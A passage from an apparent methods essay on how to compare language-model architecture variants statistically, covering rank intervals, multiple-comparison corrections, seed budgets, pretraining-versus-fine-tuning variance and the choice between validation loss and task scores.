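Five versions could be the best by suite average, while the loss separates the eight into a group of four, then GLU, then a group of three. These intervals don't correct for the 28 pairs compared. With a Bonferroni correction, the loss still separates 14 pairs, but the suite average separates only one, SwiGLU from Swish. Including sampling error would widen the intervals for the suite average further.

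Another way to get rank intervals is to rank all the models again in every bootstrap draw and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This method accounts for the error from the questions and works with any way of averaging the tasks.

Groups of tied models are easier to read but can overlap. SwiGLU is tied with ReGLU, and ReGLU with GELU, but SwiGLU is significantly better than GELU. A table can show the overlap by giving each group a letter and labeling each model with the letters of all its groups. Two models are tied if they share a letter.

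T5's developers used a simpler rule, printing in bold every score within two standard deviations of the best. For Shazeer's suite averages, the cut-off is about 73.7, so SwiGLU, GEGLU, GLU and Bilinear would be bold and ReGLU would narrowly miss. The rule needs no extra columns and discourages readers from treating the top score as the only winner. It is somewhat too strict, because it uses the standard deviation of one score rather than of the difference between two, and because the best of several scores is usually a lucky one. If eight models were equally good, about two of them would not be in bold on average.

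### A claim rewritten

QK-Norm scored 48.82 in the main results of Zhao and colleagues, and one of their baseline runs scored 48.20. Someone with only those two numbers could write:

> QK-Norm outperforms the standard Transformer, 48.8 to 48.2.

Zhao and colleagues also trained both models with three seeds. Their published t-statistic and standard deviations imply a difference of 0.64 points between the averages, which supports a more careful claim:

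> QK-Norm scored 0.6 points higher than the baseline (95% interval 0.2 to 1.1), averaged over twelve tasks and three training runs per model. The standard deviations were 0.15 for QK-Norm and 0.21 for the baseline. The 0.6-point difference (p = 0.015) does not pass a Bonferroni correction for the 19 modifications we tested. In single runs at 3 billion parameters, QK-Norm led by 1.4 points. All results apply to one set of training settings and one fixed set of questions.

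The second version still favors QK-Norm. A reader learns from it that the gain is small and probably real, and that the comparison is worth repeating with more seeds. It should also include the two validation losses.

### What it costs

Zhao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models, and each run took about 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours. Eleven runs of each of two models would therefore take about 2,800 chip-hours. Four of their six apparent gains each rest on a single run, and they wrote that the eight extra runs needed to bring these to three seeds each were beyond their budget.

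A team with a limited budget can usually do better by training every candidate once and repeating only the promising ones with new seeds than by repeating everything. The final comparison should exclude the first scores, because selecting candidates for high scores biases those scores upward. The baseline should get the most repeats, since every comparison uses it. If m candidates share a baseline and all the models, including the baseline, are equally noisy, the most efficient design gives the baseline √m times as many runs as each candidate, or about four times as many for 19 candidates.

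Repeating fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. Sellam and colleagues estimate that each pretraining run of BERT took 1,728 chip-hours. All the fine-tuning for one pretrained model, including the learning-rate search and five repeats, took about 216, though mostly on a different kind of chip.

### With only one pretraining run

A team that can afford one pretraining run per model can still repeat the fine-tuning, and on small tasks that removes much of the noise. In Knopov and Shvai's analysis of the BERT models, the pretraining seed accounted for about 13% of the variance on RTE and 38% on SST-2 and MNLI. If its share is r, the average of k fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model has a variance of

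σ² (r + (1 − r)/k)

With five fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation falls to 55% of its original value on RTE and to 71% on the other two tasks. With unlimited runs, it would still be 36% of that value on RTE and 62% on the others. The team can't measure this remaining part from its own data, so it should claim only that this pretrained model is better, not that the recipe is.

Several short pretraining runs, like those of Shazeer and of Narang and colleagues, give at least a rough noise floor for the loss. Five runs at an eighth of the full length take less compute than one more full run. The report should state how long the short runs were.

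### Loss, task scores or both

Researchers disagree about whether to compare models by loss or by task scores. Narang and colleagues relied mainly on loss, expecting improvements in perplexity to carry over to fine-tuned tasks. Chen and colleagues also ranked their models by loss. Zhao and colleagues argue for task scores, especially when a change affects the output of attention, citing failures such as that of sigmoid attention. Heineman and colleagues' results support a compromise of keeping the tasks but scoring them in bits per byte.

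For two models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, there is a strong case for using both validation loss and SuperGLUE accuracy. Loss can detect a gain too small for SuperGLUE to show, and the task scores can reveal a collapse that the loss understates. If the loss improves by more than its noise and the task scores don't change by more than theirs, the team can claim better prediction of text but not better understanding. If a task score falls by more than its noise, the drop matters even if the loss improved.
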